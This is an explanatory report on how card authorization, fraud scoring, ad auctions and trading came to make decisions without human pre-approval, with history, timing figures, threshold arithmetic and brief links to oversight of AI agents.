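# Real-time decisions that no human approves: card payments, fraud scoring, ad auctions and electronic trading

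## Real-time deadlines and the possible roles of a human in a decision

In card payments, fraud detection, online advertising and share trading, software now makes most of the individual decisions, and nobody approves them before they take effect. People still set the software's limits, decide the unusual cases it sets aside, and undo some of its mistakes later. Each field came to this arrangement differently, and it has worked better in some than in others. Companies now face a similar choice with AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human input between them.

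Card payments, fraud scoring, ad auctions and electronic trading all have real-time deadlines, after which an answer is useless because the other party has left or the system has proceeded without it. When a customer pays by card in a shop, the bank that issued the card has a few seconds to accept or refuse the purchase, a decision called authorization. Within that time, a statistical model estimates how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent, usually in tens of milliseconds. When a web page with advertising space loads, an ad exchange (a marketplace for such space) offers the space to advertisers' software, which has about a tenth of a second to bid. In electronic share trading, programs respond to a new price within milliseconds, and the fastest respond within microseconds. These times are orders of magnitude and vary from system to system.

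### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers who build control systems for aircraft and factories have a more exact vocabulary for this. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, calls a system real-time if its correctness depends on when a result arrives as well as on what the result is. He sorts tasks by what happens when they miss their deadline:

- A task is *hard* if a late result may have catastrophic consequences for the system under control. Reading the sensors of a safety-critical machine is a hard task.
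- A task is *firm* if a late result is useless but does no damage. In video playback, for example, skipping a frame does less harm than showing it late.
- A task is *soft* if a late result still has some use, at the cost of worse performance, as when a message appears on a screen a little after it should.

Torroni's lecture slides, *Real-Time Operating Systems M* (2013), show the same distinction by plotting a result's value against the time it arrives. After the deadline, a soft task's value declines, a firm task's value is zero, and a hard task's value is minus infinity.

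Ad auctions fit the firm category almost perfectly. Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bid, depending on the ad format and the type of auction, and leaves any later response out of the auction, so a late bidder loses one chance to show one ad. Some lateness is acceptable, as it would not be in a flight controller. Google's guide for bidders, *Testing and Releasing Your Application*, allows at most 2% of requests to exceed the deadline. When Edison (2025), in *RTB Breakout*, asked on Google's developer forum whether a certain timeout rate was normal, an adviser replied that some timeouts were usual but that 30% seemed excessive.

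Card authorizations also have more or less firm deadlines. If the bank's answer comes after the customer has given up, the shop loses a sale. A late fraud score can't help with the current purchase, but it keeps some value because the bank can still use it to block the next purchase on a stolen card. In trading, the type of deadline depends on the order. If an order to buy arrives late, the price is no longer available, so the deadline is firm. A late order to cancel is worse, because the old offer still stands and a faster trader can trade against it at a price its owner no longer wants. If such losses pile up quickly enough, the deadline comes close to Buttazzo's hard category.

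Most of these decisions still have firm deadlines, which leaves a little room for people. Buttazzo recommends guaranteeing before the system runs that hard tasks will meet their deadlines, but checking firm tasks as they arrive and aborting those that cannot finish in time. A bank or an advertiser, unlike the operator of a hard system, can therefore let some cases lapse or hold them for a person to decide, and accept the lost business.

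A real-time system has to respond in time for the events it handles, which doesn't always require speed. Buttazzo gives the example of a turtle, which copes with its habitat as well as a cat does with its own because the events it faces are slow enough for it. Speed is also no guarantee of responding in time, since a mouse is quick but can still be caught in a trap. By the same reasoning, a clerk who takes three minutes to approve a purchase is a good real-time system if the customer will wait four.

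How long the other side will wait is partly a matter of choice. One of Torroni's examples is the yellow phase of a traffic light, which has to last at least as long as a driver needs to notice the light, react and brake. The slides allow 0.8 seconds for noticing and 0.8 for reacting. At 50 km/h, with braking at half the acceleration of gravity, the total is about 4.5 seconds. Ad exchanges set their deadlines for computers instead of people. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, OpenRTB (the industry's ad auction specification) has a field called "tmax" for the longest time the exchange will wait, including internet delay. Under version 3.0, intermediaries are supposed to subtract their own processing time before passing a request on. Microsoft's Xandr exchange ignores the field on requests from its supply partners and sets its own maximum for each member account and data center. Exchanges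 could choose longer deadlines, but the person loading the page would have to wait longer.

### How quickly a person can answer

The lower bound on human response time is simple reaction time, the time someone needs to respond to a signal they are expecting. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. The uncorrected mean rose from 218 in the youngest group to 239 in the oldest. Other large studies report means from 233 to 397 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment accounts for part of that spread.

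A human approver would be slower than these figures suggest, because the volunteers knew what was coming and had only one possible response. Even so, they took an estimated 131 milliseconds to notice the bull's eye, longer than a 100-millisecond ad deadline. The researchers also counted any press within 110 milliseconds of the stimulus as a false alarm. By that standard, anyone who approved an ad bid within 100 milliseconds would be pressing the button before seeing the bid. People are slower outside the laboratory. The allowance for a driver to notice and react in Torroni's slides is 1.6 seconds, about seven times the laboratory mean.

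To approve a payment or a trade, a person has to read the case, compare it with something they know, and decide, rather than just react. Doing that with any care takes minutes, and three minutes is 1,800 times as long as a 100-millisecond auction. So no person can approve individual decisions before the deadline in ad bidding, fast trading, or fraud scoring as banks now run it. The shop counter is the exception, since a few seconds is enough for a glance, and a customer might put up with a short telephone call.

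### Four roles

The word "oversight" covers several jobs that relate to the deadline in quite different ways.

*Pre-approval* is a person's consent to a single decision before it takes effect. It is the only human role described here that always has to fit within the deadline.

In *rule-setting*, people fix limits, thresholds and lists in advance, and the software applies them to each case. A trading firm might cap the size of any single order, or an advertiser might list the websites where its ads must not appear. People can spend a month setting a rule, but they have trouble foreseeing every case it will apply to.

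In *exception handling*, people decide only the cases that the software sets aside for them. This can work as pre-approval only when a case can wait. Otherwise, somebody has to decide beforehand what happens to the case in the meantime. A bank that wants an analyst to look at a suspicious purchase usually has to refuse the purchase or let it through first, so the analyst reviews it only afterwards.

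In *after-the-fact review*, people examine decisions that have already taken effect and can correct, refund or cancel some of them. This review has no real-time deadline, but it depends on whether the decisions can be reversed. A bank can return the money for a disputed purchase. An advertiser can also get its money back, but the audience has already seen the ad.

Proposals for AI agents combine the same roles under newer names. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that routine work go ahead without approval while it stays inside a "declared envelope", and that a person step in when the agent is uncertain or an action is high-stakes or irreversible. This combines rule-setting with exception handling and keeps some pre-approval for actions that can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollbacks and kill switches (controls that stop a system and cancel its open actions)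 might not work for agents, and may be impossible to use where an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. Review of card payments benefits from an old and well-developed system of refunds, but some agents may have no equivalent.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of waiting

Even when a decision has no deadline and a person could approve every case, waiting for that person adds a delay, which takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster. The usual way to calculate this share comes from computer design.

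Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, was arguing against computers built out of many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in the programs of his day were housekeeping, the management of data, and these had to run one after another. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. On those numbers, housekeeping alone would limit the gain to five to seven times, however many processors shared the rest. His paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name:

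$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + p/N}$$

Here *s* is the fraction of time spent on work that must run in sequence, *p* is the remaining fraction (*s* + *p* = 1), and *N* is the number of processors or, more generally, the factor by which the remaining work speeds up. As *N* grows, *p*/*N* approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/*s*.

The sequential part can also be a person's approval. If a task takes 10 minutes of work and 2 minutes of approval, *s* is one sixth. Software that does the work 100 times faster cuts it to 0.1 minutes, so the whole task takes 2.1 minutes instead of 12, a gain of 5.7 times. Even if the work took no time, the 2 minutes of approval would remain, so the gain cannot exceed 6 times. Approval was 17% of the total time before and is 95% afterwards, so anyone seeking further savings will look there first. If a person approves only one case in ten, approval averages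 0.2 minutes per case and the gain rises to 40 times.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people do with AI agents, where *s* is the novel part of a task, which needs human judgement. Adding agents then speeds up only the routine part. The paper supports this with a model and simulations of that model. The simulations check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they don't test whether real work behaves that way.

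Gustafson wanted to show that Amdahl's pessimism rests on a hidden assumption that the amount of work stays fixed. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics problems on 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 times. They achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times by giving the bigger machine a bigger problem. The parallel part grew with the machine, while the sequential part hardly grew.

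Whether human approval can escape this limit in the same way depends on the person's role. If a person must approve each case in advance, a hundred times as many cases need a hundred times as many approvals, so the sequential part grows in proportion to the rest of the work. A rule takes the same time to write whether it covers ten cases or ten million. If a person spends 2 minutes writing a rule and the faster software then runs for 10 minutes, it completes work that used to take 1,000 minutes. The whole process is then 83.5 times faster (1,002 divided by 12), compared with 5.7 times when a person approved the single task, but no person has looked at any particular case.

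### Deadline or volume

Both the speed and the volume of automated decisions help explain why people no longer approve each one in advance, and the volume would have been enough on its own. A person who needs two minutes per approval gets through 30 an hour, or 240 in an eight-hour day. A system that makes a million decisions a day would need more than 4,000 such people, even if every decision could wait a week.

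Even those 4,000 people might not be meaningfully approving anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents producing more than their reviewers can examine. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, repeated requests make approval a reflex, and people eventually lose the skills they need to catch mistakes, possibly long before anything visibly fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person judging whether an agent's steps are accurate and safe is often also trying to get their own work done with it. These arguments concern AI agents and draw on older research into human attention, not on measurements from banks or exchanges. But long queues and tired reviewers are enough to cause these problems, and a payments department can have both.

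*Regulating AI Agents* names speed and scale together as obstacles to human oversight. They need to be separated here, and two hypothetical changes help. If every case could wait a day and still nobody would pay people to approve each one, then volume and labour cost are enough to explain why no human approves them. If clerks were free and unlimited in number, they still could not answer in time for an ad bid, but one might well be able to for a purchase at a shop counter.

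Both explanations can be true of the same system today, so the evidence has to come from the order of events. A deadline can be a consequence of automation as well as a cause. Once software makes the decision, the system's operator can shorten the deadline to one no person could meet, and a later observer will find a deadline that seems to have ruled people out from the start. The question for each field is therefore whether the deadline ended pre-approval or volume and labour cost had already ended it. The answer matters for AI agents because much of what people ask them to do has no real-time deadline.

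## Card purchases: from floor limits and telephone calls to automatic authorization

Of the fields in this report, card payments are the one where people could most plausibly have gone on approving every case, and for some years people approved some purchases by telephone. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) describes how this worked and is based on the trade press of the time and interviews with people who had run the system.

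Bank of America launched the BankAmericard credit card in California in 1958. According to Federal Reserve History's *Electronic Point-of-Sale Payments* (2024), the bank began licensing the card to other banks in 1966. The card program became a separate company, National BankAmericard Inc., in 1970, which took the name Visa in 1976.

### A purchase in 1968

Banks gave each merchant a floor limit, an amount below which the merchant could accept a card without asking for approval. The term came from department stores, where it meant the amount that shop-floor staff could approve without telephoning the finance department. In 1968 an ordinary shop typically had a limit of $50, or $100 if the customer's card had a star on the front. Airlines and hotels had higher limits.

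For a purchase above the limit, Stearns describes the following steps:

1. The merchant telephoned the authorization center of its own bank (the acquirer) and read out the details to an employee known as an authorizer.
2. The authorizer looked at the first four digits of the card number to see which bank had issued the card.
3. If it was the same bank, the authorizer searched a printed list of "hot" cards, which were stolen or blocked. Then the authorizer found the customer's page in a massive binder, read the balance, credit limit and payment history, and checked a handwritten list of approvals given since the last printing.
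4. If it was a different bank, the authorizer put the merchant on hold and telephoned or telexed the issuer. A second authorizer there went through the same kinds of papers and gave an answer, which the first one passed on.
5. The merchant wrote the approval code on the sales slip and the customer signed it.

This was pre-approval by someone with the account in front of them. It took five to twenty minutes on average, according to estimates from the time. One of Stearns's interviewees remembered needing 15 to 20 minutes to buy something for $35, "which didn't make you very popular at the point of sale".

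Much of that time was spent waiting for the merchant to reach its bank and for that bank to reach the cardholder's bank, rather than on anyone's judgement. Two banks in Seattle and Tacoma, about 30 miles apart, had so many customers shopping in each other's city that their authorization centers called each other in the morning and kept the line open. Their authorizers could then decide on purchases quickly over a speakerphone. More staff and telephone lines would presumably have shortened the wait elsewhere too, but they would have cost money.

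### Why fraud gathered below the floor limit

If a merchant followed the rules but accepted a stolen card, the issuer took the loss, whereas the merchant took the loss on a bad check. Issuers therefore wanted to authorize every purchase. But on a small purchase, the labour and telephone calls would have cost more than the issuer earned, and the delay might have led the customer to pay cash instead. The floor limit was a compromise, based on the reasonable guess that an expensive purchase from a jeweler is riskier than a cheap one from a shoe shop.

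The banks had not anticipated how quickly thieves would learn the limits and make many purchases just under them. They had also made cards easy to steal by mailing them to people who had not asked for them. Congress banned this practice in 1970. A thief who took a new card from a mailbox could use it for a week or more before the issuer saw the first sales slip. The customer didn't know the card existed and would get no statement for over a month.

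Below the floor limit, merchants were responsible for the remaining defences against fraud. Banks mailed them warnings about stolen cards, which they commonly ignored, and cashiers were supposed to compare signatures, but few did. Above the limit, some merchants avoided the telephone call by encouraging customers to pay by cash or check. Others judged the customer by appearance, or wrote down an approval code from an earlier sale, knowing that the issuer was unlikely to notice. Suburban merchants were particularly afraid of insulting their customers by checking on them.

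Nobody knows how much of the banks' losses came from this. Federal Reserve studies found that total losses on bank cards rose from $12 million in 1967 to $115.5 million in 1970, but those totals include customers' unpaid bills. The Nilson Report, an industry newsletter, put fraud alone at $2.2 million in 1969. Several of Stearns's interviewees disputed the newsletter's accuracy, and banks had good reason to understate the problem. Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a security writer's commentary on the thesis, suggests that banks tolerated a good deal of fraud because cards were one of the few ways they had to attract new customers.

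### The first computers to decide

National Data Corporation (NDC) of Atlanta, which processed card transactions for banks and oil companies, seems to have been the first firm to authorize purchases by computer. It began operating in 1968. Merchants still telephoned, but the clerk who answered typed the details into a terminal, and a central computer applied the rules each subscribing bank had chosen. A local authorization took 22 seconds on average.

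Most subscribers chose *negative* authorization, in which the computer approved a purchase unless the card appeared in a file of bad accounts. This was the hot-card list in electronic form, and it too could stop only cards that someone had already reported. Other subscribers chose *positive* authorization, in which the computer stored the amount each customer could still spend and the customer's purchases from the past seven days, and checked each new purchase against them. This was closer to the binder of account sheets, and it could stop a purchase that exceeded the customer's credit even if nobody had reported the card.

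NDC's clerks had no say in the result, so no human approved these purchases any longer, although a person was still on the line. The bank's staff now set the rules instead.

Credit Systems Inc. (CSI) processed cards in four midwestern and southern states for Interbank, the rival network that later became MasterCard. In early 1971 it let merchants enter a purchase on a touch-tone telephone, guided by a recorded voice. If the rules allowed the purchase, another recording gave the approval. CSI had no recording for a refusal. Any purchase the rules didn't allow went to a human authorizer, who looked at the account on a screen and decided.

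The news report that Stearns relied on gave no reason for this design. He guesses that a person was meant to check first because a mistaken refusal would embarrass a good customer, or that a refusal from a machine would have seemed rude in 1971. Either way, CSI used people where it thought a mistake would do the most harm. They could step in before the purchase took effect because the customer was still at the counter and expected to wait for minutes anyway.

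Neither firm had solved the problem of the distant issuer, because their computers held records only for their own subscribers. Omniswitch, which began serving New York merchants in June 1970, faced the problem from the start because First National City Bank, one of the big local issuers, didn't want to put its customer records on a shared computer. Omniswitch therefore left the records where they were and used the first digits of the card number to forward each request to the right issuer's computer. There were two issuers' computers, one across the room and the other about nine miles away.

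The issuer's computer could approve a purchase, deny it, or send back a "referral", which meant the operator should connect the merchant with the issuer's staff. Card networks kept the referral for decades as a way to handle exceptions.

In 1971 Omniswitch tested terminals that read a card's magnetic stripe at the merchant's counter, and the average authorization time fell to 15 seconds. This was almost too fast for the merchants, so Omniswitch added a delay to give them time to react. NDC's terminals, which scanned the raised characters on the card, took seven seconds.

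### BASE and approval in the issuer's absence

NBI wanted a fast connection between its member banks across the country. In April 1973 it started the BankAmericard Authorization System Experimental, or BASE. A central computer in San Mateo, California, passed requests and answers between the banks' authorization centers. An authorization between two banks, which had taken four to five minutes, could now take 56 seconds.

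That figure applied only where the issuer's own computer had a direct link to BASE, and only four banks had one at the start. Everywhere else, the request appeared on a terminal in the issuer's authorization center. Many centers received so few requests that often nobody was sitting at the terminal, so NBI persuaded the manufacturer to add a small bell. When it rang, an authorizer looked up the account in the bank's computer or in the same kind of printed reports as before, and typed in the answer. According to Stearns's *Automating Authorization* (2011), authorizations from these issuers took closer to a minute and a half on average.

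Judging by the two averages, sending the request by computer instead of by a second telephone call saved about three minutes, even with a person at the far end. Connecting the issuer's computer directly, so that no person had to read the screen and type, saved roughly another half minute. The comparison is approximate because some of the authorizers were reading the answer off a computer. Still, most of the improvement came from better communications rather than from removing the person.

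The 30 seconds may not have mattered to customers. Stearns argues that once a wait is short enough, people stop caring whether a rival system is faster. He thinks 56 seconds was short enough in 1973 for a card to compete with cash and checks, but that the longest wait people will accept tends to shrink over time.

If the issuer didn't answer, BASE could "stand in" for it, and the central computer approved or refused the purchase itself. It used a negative file, a file of recent account activity and rules that the issuer had set beforehand. When the issuer's system came back, BASE notified it of everything that had happened in the meantime. BASE also had a "VIP file" of card numbers that it approved automatically, without consulting the issuer.

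With stand-in processing, a sale could go through even when the bank didn't answer. The bank accepted the risk of paying for purchases it had not seen, and limited that risk through its rules. Stand-in processing has outlasted the original system. *Merchant Network Updates Fall 2021* (2021), a notice to merchants from the payment processor FIS, describes Visa standing in when an issuer refuses a refund with an invalid code, unless the issuer doesn't permit this.

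### Cheap terminals and the end of the floor limit

BASE did not affect purchases under the floor limit, which were the majority. As late as 1980, merchants obtained authorization for only 12 to 15 percent of purchases involving two banks. For the rest, no person or computer at any bank approved the purchase before the customer left with the goods.

A working alternative had existed since October 1971, when a bank in Columbus, Ohio, installed 58 terminals at 29 merchants in a wealthy suburb. The bank set a zero floor limit, meaning that a computer authorized every credit purchase, whatever the amount. It called the test a success, although the 20,000 residents who received cards made only about one purchase each in the first hundred days.

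The equipment was too expensive for small shops. Terminals cost $1,000 to $2,000 each and needed a dedicated line with a monthly fee. In 1979 Visa began a project to develop a simple terminal that would cost less than $500 and dial out on the merchant's ordinary telephone line. Visa ordered 800 of them and ran a trial from June 1980 to December 1981, in which merchants authorized every purchase. An authorization typically took 20 seconds, less than half as long as a spoken one.

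According to Visa's report on the trial, merchants recovered more than 3,000 cards, and the system refused over 10,000 purchases that would have gone through under the old procedure. One bank reported that a thief ran out of the store when he saw the stolen card go through the terminal. Chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant, fell by 82 percent.

To encourage merchants' banks to install the terminals, Visa cut the fee they paid issuers on terminal-authorized purchases to one percent, about a fifth below the average. Large issuers stood to lose income. Dee Hock, who ran Visa, wanted the board to commit the member banks to authorizing 80 percent of purchases between banks within five years. He left the proposal off the agenda of a 1982 board meeting in Bermuda, waited until enough of its likely opponents had left for their flights, and then won a unanimous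 vote. Reaching the target took seven years, mainly because larger merchants bought new equipment only on their own planning cycles. Floor limits disappeared only after the cheap terminals had spread.

People lost the job of authorizing purchases partly because they were too slow. Merchants complained about the telephone calls and avoided them, and a system that took twenty minutes per purchase could not have grown much. But the wait is hard to separate from the labour cost, since a merchant who couldn't get through was often waiting for an authorizer to become available. The speakerphone in Tacoma and the bell on the BASE terminal suggest that people with good communications could answer within a minute or two. If clerks had cost nothing and been unlimited in number, that might have been fast enough for most customers in 1973.

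At the wages banks paid, having staff review every card purchase would have been too expensive. Even if customers had been willing to wait until the next day, no bank would have paid someone to read through an account before approving a $12 purchase. Volume and labour cost therefore explain more of the move to automatic authorization than the deadline does, and millisecond speed was not a factor.

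Under floor limits, people approved only the larger purchases. Once software took over, banks began checking the small ones too, so there were far more approval decisions than before, with hardly any people making them.

### The doubtful cases

American Express ran its own card network and kept a large staff to handle purchases that its authorization system did not decide by itself. In the late 1980s it gave part of this work to the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from the knowledge of experienced staff). According to *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), the system was introduced across the United States in November 1989.

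The main authorization system referred doubtful purchases to the Assistant, which settled some automatically and passed the rest to human authorizers with its recommendations. The authorizers therefore saw only the purchases that neither system had settled. They could still consider circumstances that the rules could not cover, such as a family emergency described by the customer.

The company wanted fewer cases to reach people, and the paper lists "referral reduction" as one of the three main uses of such systems. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reported in the 1990s that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers, with estimated savings in the tens of millions of dollars. The vendor claimed on BizRules, a consultant's website, that the system had run continuously for 13 years and that five people maintained it. According to both sources, the savings came from labour,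 though magazine and vendor claims like these are hard to check.

A second American Express program, the Credit Assistant, is better evidence on the question of deadlines. The program, which is the main subject of the 1992 paper, helped analysts review customers' accounts for bad debt and possible fraud. An account could stay under review for weeks, so nobody was waiting at a counter for the decision. Before the program, an analyst needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case. Afterwards, one transaction could gather the information and recommend what to do. If the number of cases was unexpectedly high, managers could use a control panel to give the program more authority to resolve certain cases without a person, so how much people decided depended on the day's workload.

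On the bank card networks, the equivalent was the "refer to issuer" response, code 01 in the message format that banks share. The merchant has to telephone, and someone at the issuer then approves or declines the purchase, possibly after asking the customer some questions. Visa (1991) applied for a Canadian patent on a network for routing these calls between merchants and issuers, so it was still worth designing systems for them at that time.

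Later evidence of telephone authorization comes mostly from instructions to staff. MIT's *Entering Orders with Verbal Authorizations* (2002) explained that when the automatic system declined an order, a person could sometimes get it approved by calling the processing company. The University of Rochester's *Process for Telephone/Voice Authorization of Credit Card Transactions* (2006) was still being revised in November 2016. An undated help page for merchants, *Voice Authorization Instructions*, lists numbers to call when the terminal shows "Call".

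None of these documents gives the number of calls, so the decline of voice referrals has to be inferred. Online shopping suggests such a decline, because no cashier is there to make a call while the customer waits. The card networks' newer rules also concentrate on what the merchant's software should do after a refusal. Since April 2020, Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* have required issuers to send a code giving the reason for each decline, with the codes sorted into four categories.

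TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates*, a processor's guide, describes four categories of refusal. In one, the issuer will never approve and the merchant must not try again. In another, the issuer can't approve at the moment and the merchant may try up to 20 times in 30 days. A third covers errors in the data, and the last is for generic refusals, on which Visa can charge issuers a fee. Software can follow all of these instructions without a telephone call.

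### Current volume, and purchases that still go through offline

In 2007 Stearns reported that Visa's computers cleared more than 120 million transactions a night. At two minutes per approval, that volume would require 500,000 authorizers working eight-hour shifts. NDC's clerks took only 22 seconds per purchase because they had no judgement to exercise, but even at that speed the work would require about 92,000 of them.

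Bátiz-Lazo and Del Angel (2016), in *The Dawn of the Plastic Jungle*, repeat a much larger figure from Visa, which stated that it handled an average of 56,000 transactions per second in early 2015. That would be about 4.8 billion a day, or two for each of the 2.4 billion Visa cards then in existence. The figure is more likely to be the network's capacity than its average traffic.

The customer's wait has changed much less than transaction volume. According to a recent Visa announcement on FF News, a financial technology news site, issuers approve or decline purchases "within seconds". The best terminals already returned answers that quickly in 1971.

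Some purchases still go through without an answer from the issuer. On an aircraft without a connection, the crew's terminal can accept a card and send the transaction after landing. A chip card can carry a small spending limit set by the issuer, and the terminal can approve purchases within it without contacting the issuer. Some metro gates check the card against a list of blocked cards and let the passenger through, because crowds would build up if each passenger had to wait even a few seconds. The operator asks the issuer for the money later. Visa also exempted mass transit when it began requiring merchants worldwide to get authorization for refunds in April 2020. The metro gate works much as an ordinary shop did in 1968, with a list of bad cards and an amount small enough to risk, but its list is electronic and it checks every card, which shops did not always do.

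## Card fraud scoring: a model decides and analysts check the alerts

Neither a list of bad cards nor a credit check stops a thief who uses a stolen card before its owner reports the theft. To catch the thief before then, a bank has to guess from the purchase itself whether the cardholder is making it. In the early 1990s, banks still did this with crude rules and many telephone calls.

### Mellon Bank's telephone calls

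Mellon Bank's card unit in Delaware had 1.6 million accounts, and its computer flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. The rule made no allowance for holidays or customers who shop a lot. According to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, the bank's staff had to investigate up to 1,000 flagged transactions a day. They narrowed these down, telephoned about 150 cardholders a day, and found one fraud a week.

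In 1993 the bank switched to a neural network from Nestor, a company in Rhode Island. A neural network is a statistical model with many weights, which are adjusted in training until the model's output fits a set of known examples. Seven months later, the system was flagging about 400 accounts a day, and about 120 calls a day turned up four frauds.

Assuming a seven-day week, staff made 1,050 calls for each fraud found under the old rule (150 times 7) and 30 with the network. They were making almost as many calls as before, so nearly all of the improvement came from calling different people. This before-and-after comparison covers one bank and relies on its fraud manager's account. Fraud may also have changed in the meantime, though it would have had to change enormously to explain a 35-fold difference.

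Ghosh and Reilly (1994), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, described a more careful test. They trained a network on a card issuer's past transactions, including fraud from lost, stolen and counterfeit cards and from mail orders, and tested it on all account activity from the following two months. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the issuer's rules did, with about a twentieth of the false alarms. Testing on later data is fair because thieves change their methods and a bank can only use a model on future transactions. However, Reilly was a vice president at Nestor, so this is also a vendor's result.

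Before the change, a flagged account at Mellon stayed blocked for 11 days until an investigator took it on. Afterwards the wait was two days. The delay occurred because the bank had more flagged accounts than its staff could get through, not because of a real-time deadline. Customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong, had no working card while they waited.

### How Falcon scores a purchase

Nestor's main competitor was HNC, a San Diego company that had started with government contracts. HNC had originally used its networks to look for tanks hidden among boulders and trees. It introduced its fraud system, Falcon, in September 1992, according to a press release that Strickland forwarded to a mailing list (*Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*, 1993). By late 1993, Falcon was examining nearly 25 million accounts for nine large clients.

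A small group of competing banks had agreed to pool their transaction records so that HNC could train the model on the combined data. FICO, the credit score company, bought HNC ten years later. Siegel (2024), a consultant who admires the system, reports that over 9,000 banks now contribute records and that Falcon screens purchases on 2.6 billion cards.

A score starts with a profile of the cardholder. Rereading years of purchases each time the card is used would take too long, so the system keeps a short numerical summary of each account and updates it after every purchase. For example, the new average purchase can be nine tenths of the old average plus one tenth of the latest amount. Horan, who ran FICO's fraud business, dates this technique to 1992 in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (2014).

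The system then compares the new purchase with the profile and adds facts about the merchant, the place, the time and the terminal. These inputs are called features. *Real-world data*, in the online Fraud Detection Handbook, describes a very simple model trained on real transactions. In that model, the main sign of fraud was a combination of two features, a card terminal recently involved in fraud and a customer who had made at least 14 purchases in the previous 24 hours. Mellon's old rule counted only purchases and raised an alert when the count reached five.

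Training requires past transactions labelled 1 for fraud or 0 for genuine. Fraud is so rare that a model could label every purchase genuine and be right more than 99% of the time. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues dealt with this by training 100 decision trees, each on all the fraud examples and a random selection of the genuine ones, and combining their outputs. The model gives each new purchase a score, which can be read as a probability of fraud.

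According to FICO's *Infographic*, Falcon takes 40 to 60 milliseconds to do all this and makes 15,000 calculations in that time. The timing comes from the vendor's marketing material, but it is plausible for a model whose account summaries are prepared in advance.

Not every bank uses its model before the customer gets an answer. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day. It has five layers:

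1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Blocking rules, which investigators write, refuse obviously suspicious purchases. Everything that passes is authorized.
3. Scoring rules, also written by investigators, give the authorized purchase a score. A purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent might get 0.95.
4. The trained model gives its own score.
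5. Investigators check the purchases with the highest scores.

The first two layers work in milliseconds. The model runs after authorization, so it can't stop the purchase it is scoring, but it can stop the next one on the same card. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) studied a working system and found that more than 90% of defrauded accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour, and 30% within a day.

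### Where to set the threshold

The bank sets score thresholds above which it declines the purchase, asks the customer for proof of identity (such as a code sent to their phone), or puts the case in an analyst's queue. People now influence individual purchases mainly by setting these thresholds.

The rarity of fraud makes the choice awkward. In the two sets of European online purchases that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, 0.19% and 0.24% were fraudulent. Take a million purchases, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and suppose that a bank can choose among three thresholds for declining. The detection rates here are invented, but the pattern is typical:

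| Threshold | Fraud stopped | Fraud missed | Genuine purchases declined | Total cost, in units of one fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,600 (80%) | 400 | 9,980 (1%) | 1,398 |
| Middle | 1,200 (60%) | 800 | 1,996 (0.2%) | 1,000 |
| High | 800 (40%) | 1,200 | 499 (0.05%) | 1,250 |

At the low threshold, the bank declines only 1% of honest purchases, but that is six honest purchases for every fraud it stops. The last column assumes that a false decline costs a tenth as much as a missed fraud, the ratio used in a worked example in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). At that ratio, the middle threshold costs the least. The high threshold would cost the least if a false decline cost half as much as a missed fraud, and the low threshold would cost the least if it cost a fiftieth as much.

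The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a purchase is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *c* the cost of declining a genuine purchase. Approving costs *pL* on average and declining costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so the bank should decline when

$$p > \frac{c}{L + c}$$

If *c* is a tenth of *L*, the cut-off is one eleventh, or about 9%. A bank following this rule will decline some purchases that are about ten times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. If *c* is a fixed $10, the cut-off is 9% for a $100 purchase but only 1% for a $1,000 purchase. Floor limits were based on a similar idea, that expensive purchases deserve more suspicion.

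The formula is exact, but *c* is largely a guess because the bank can't easily find out whether a customer declined at a restaurant will shrug it off or stop using the card for good. Whoever picks *c* effectively decides how many honest customers the bank will refuse.

Setting the threshold high bothers fewer people, but it misses the fraud that gets only moderate scores. There can be a lot of this fraud, because far more purchases have moderate scores than extreme ones. Mellon's fraud manager said that the bank caught most of its fraud in the lower range of scores.

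### Analysts see only what the model flags

Many banks therefore use two thresholds. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) describes the policy as approving payments that score at or below the lower threshold, blocking those at or above the upper one, and sending the rest to an analyst. The analyst looks at the card's recent purchases, usually calls the cardholder, and marks the case as genuine or fraudulent.

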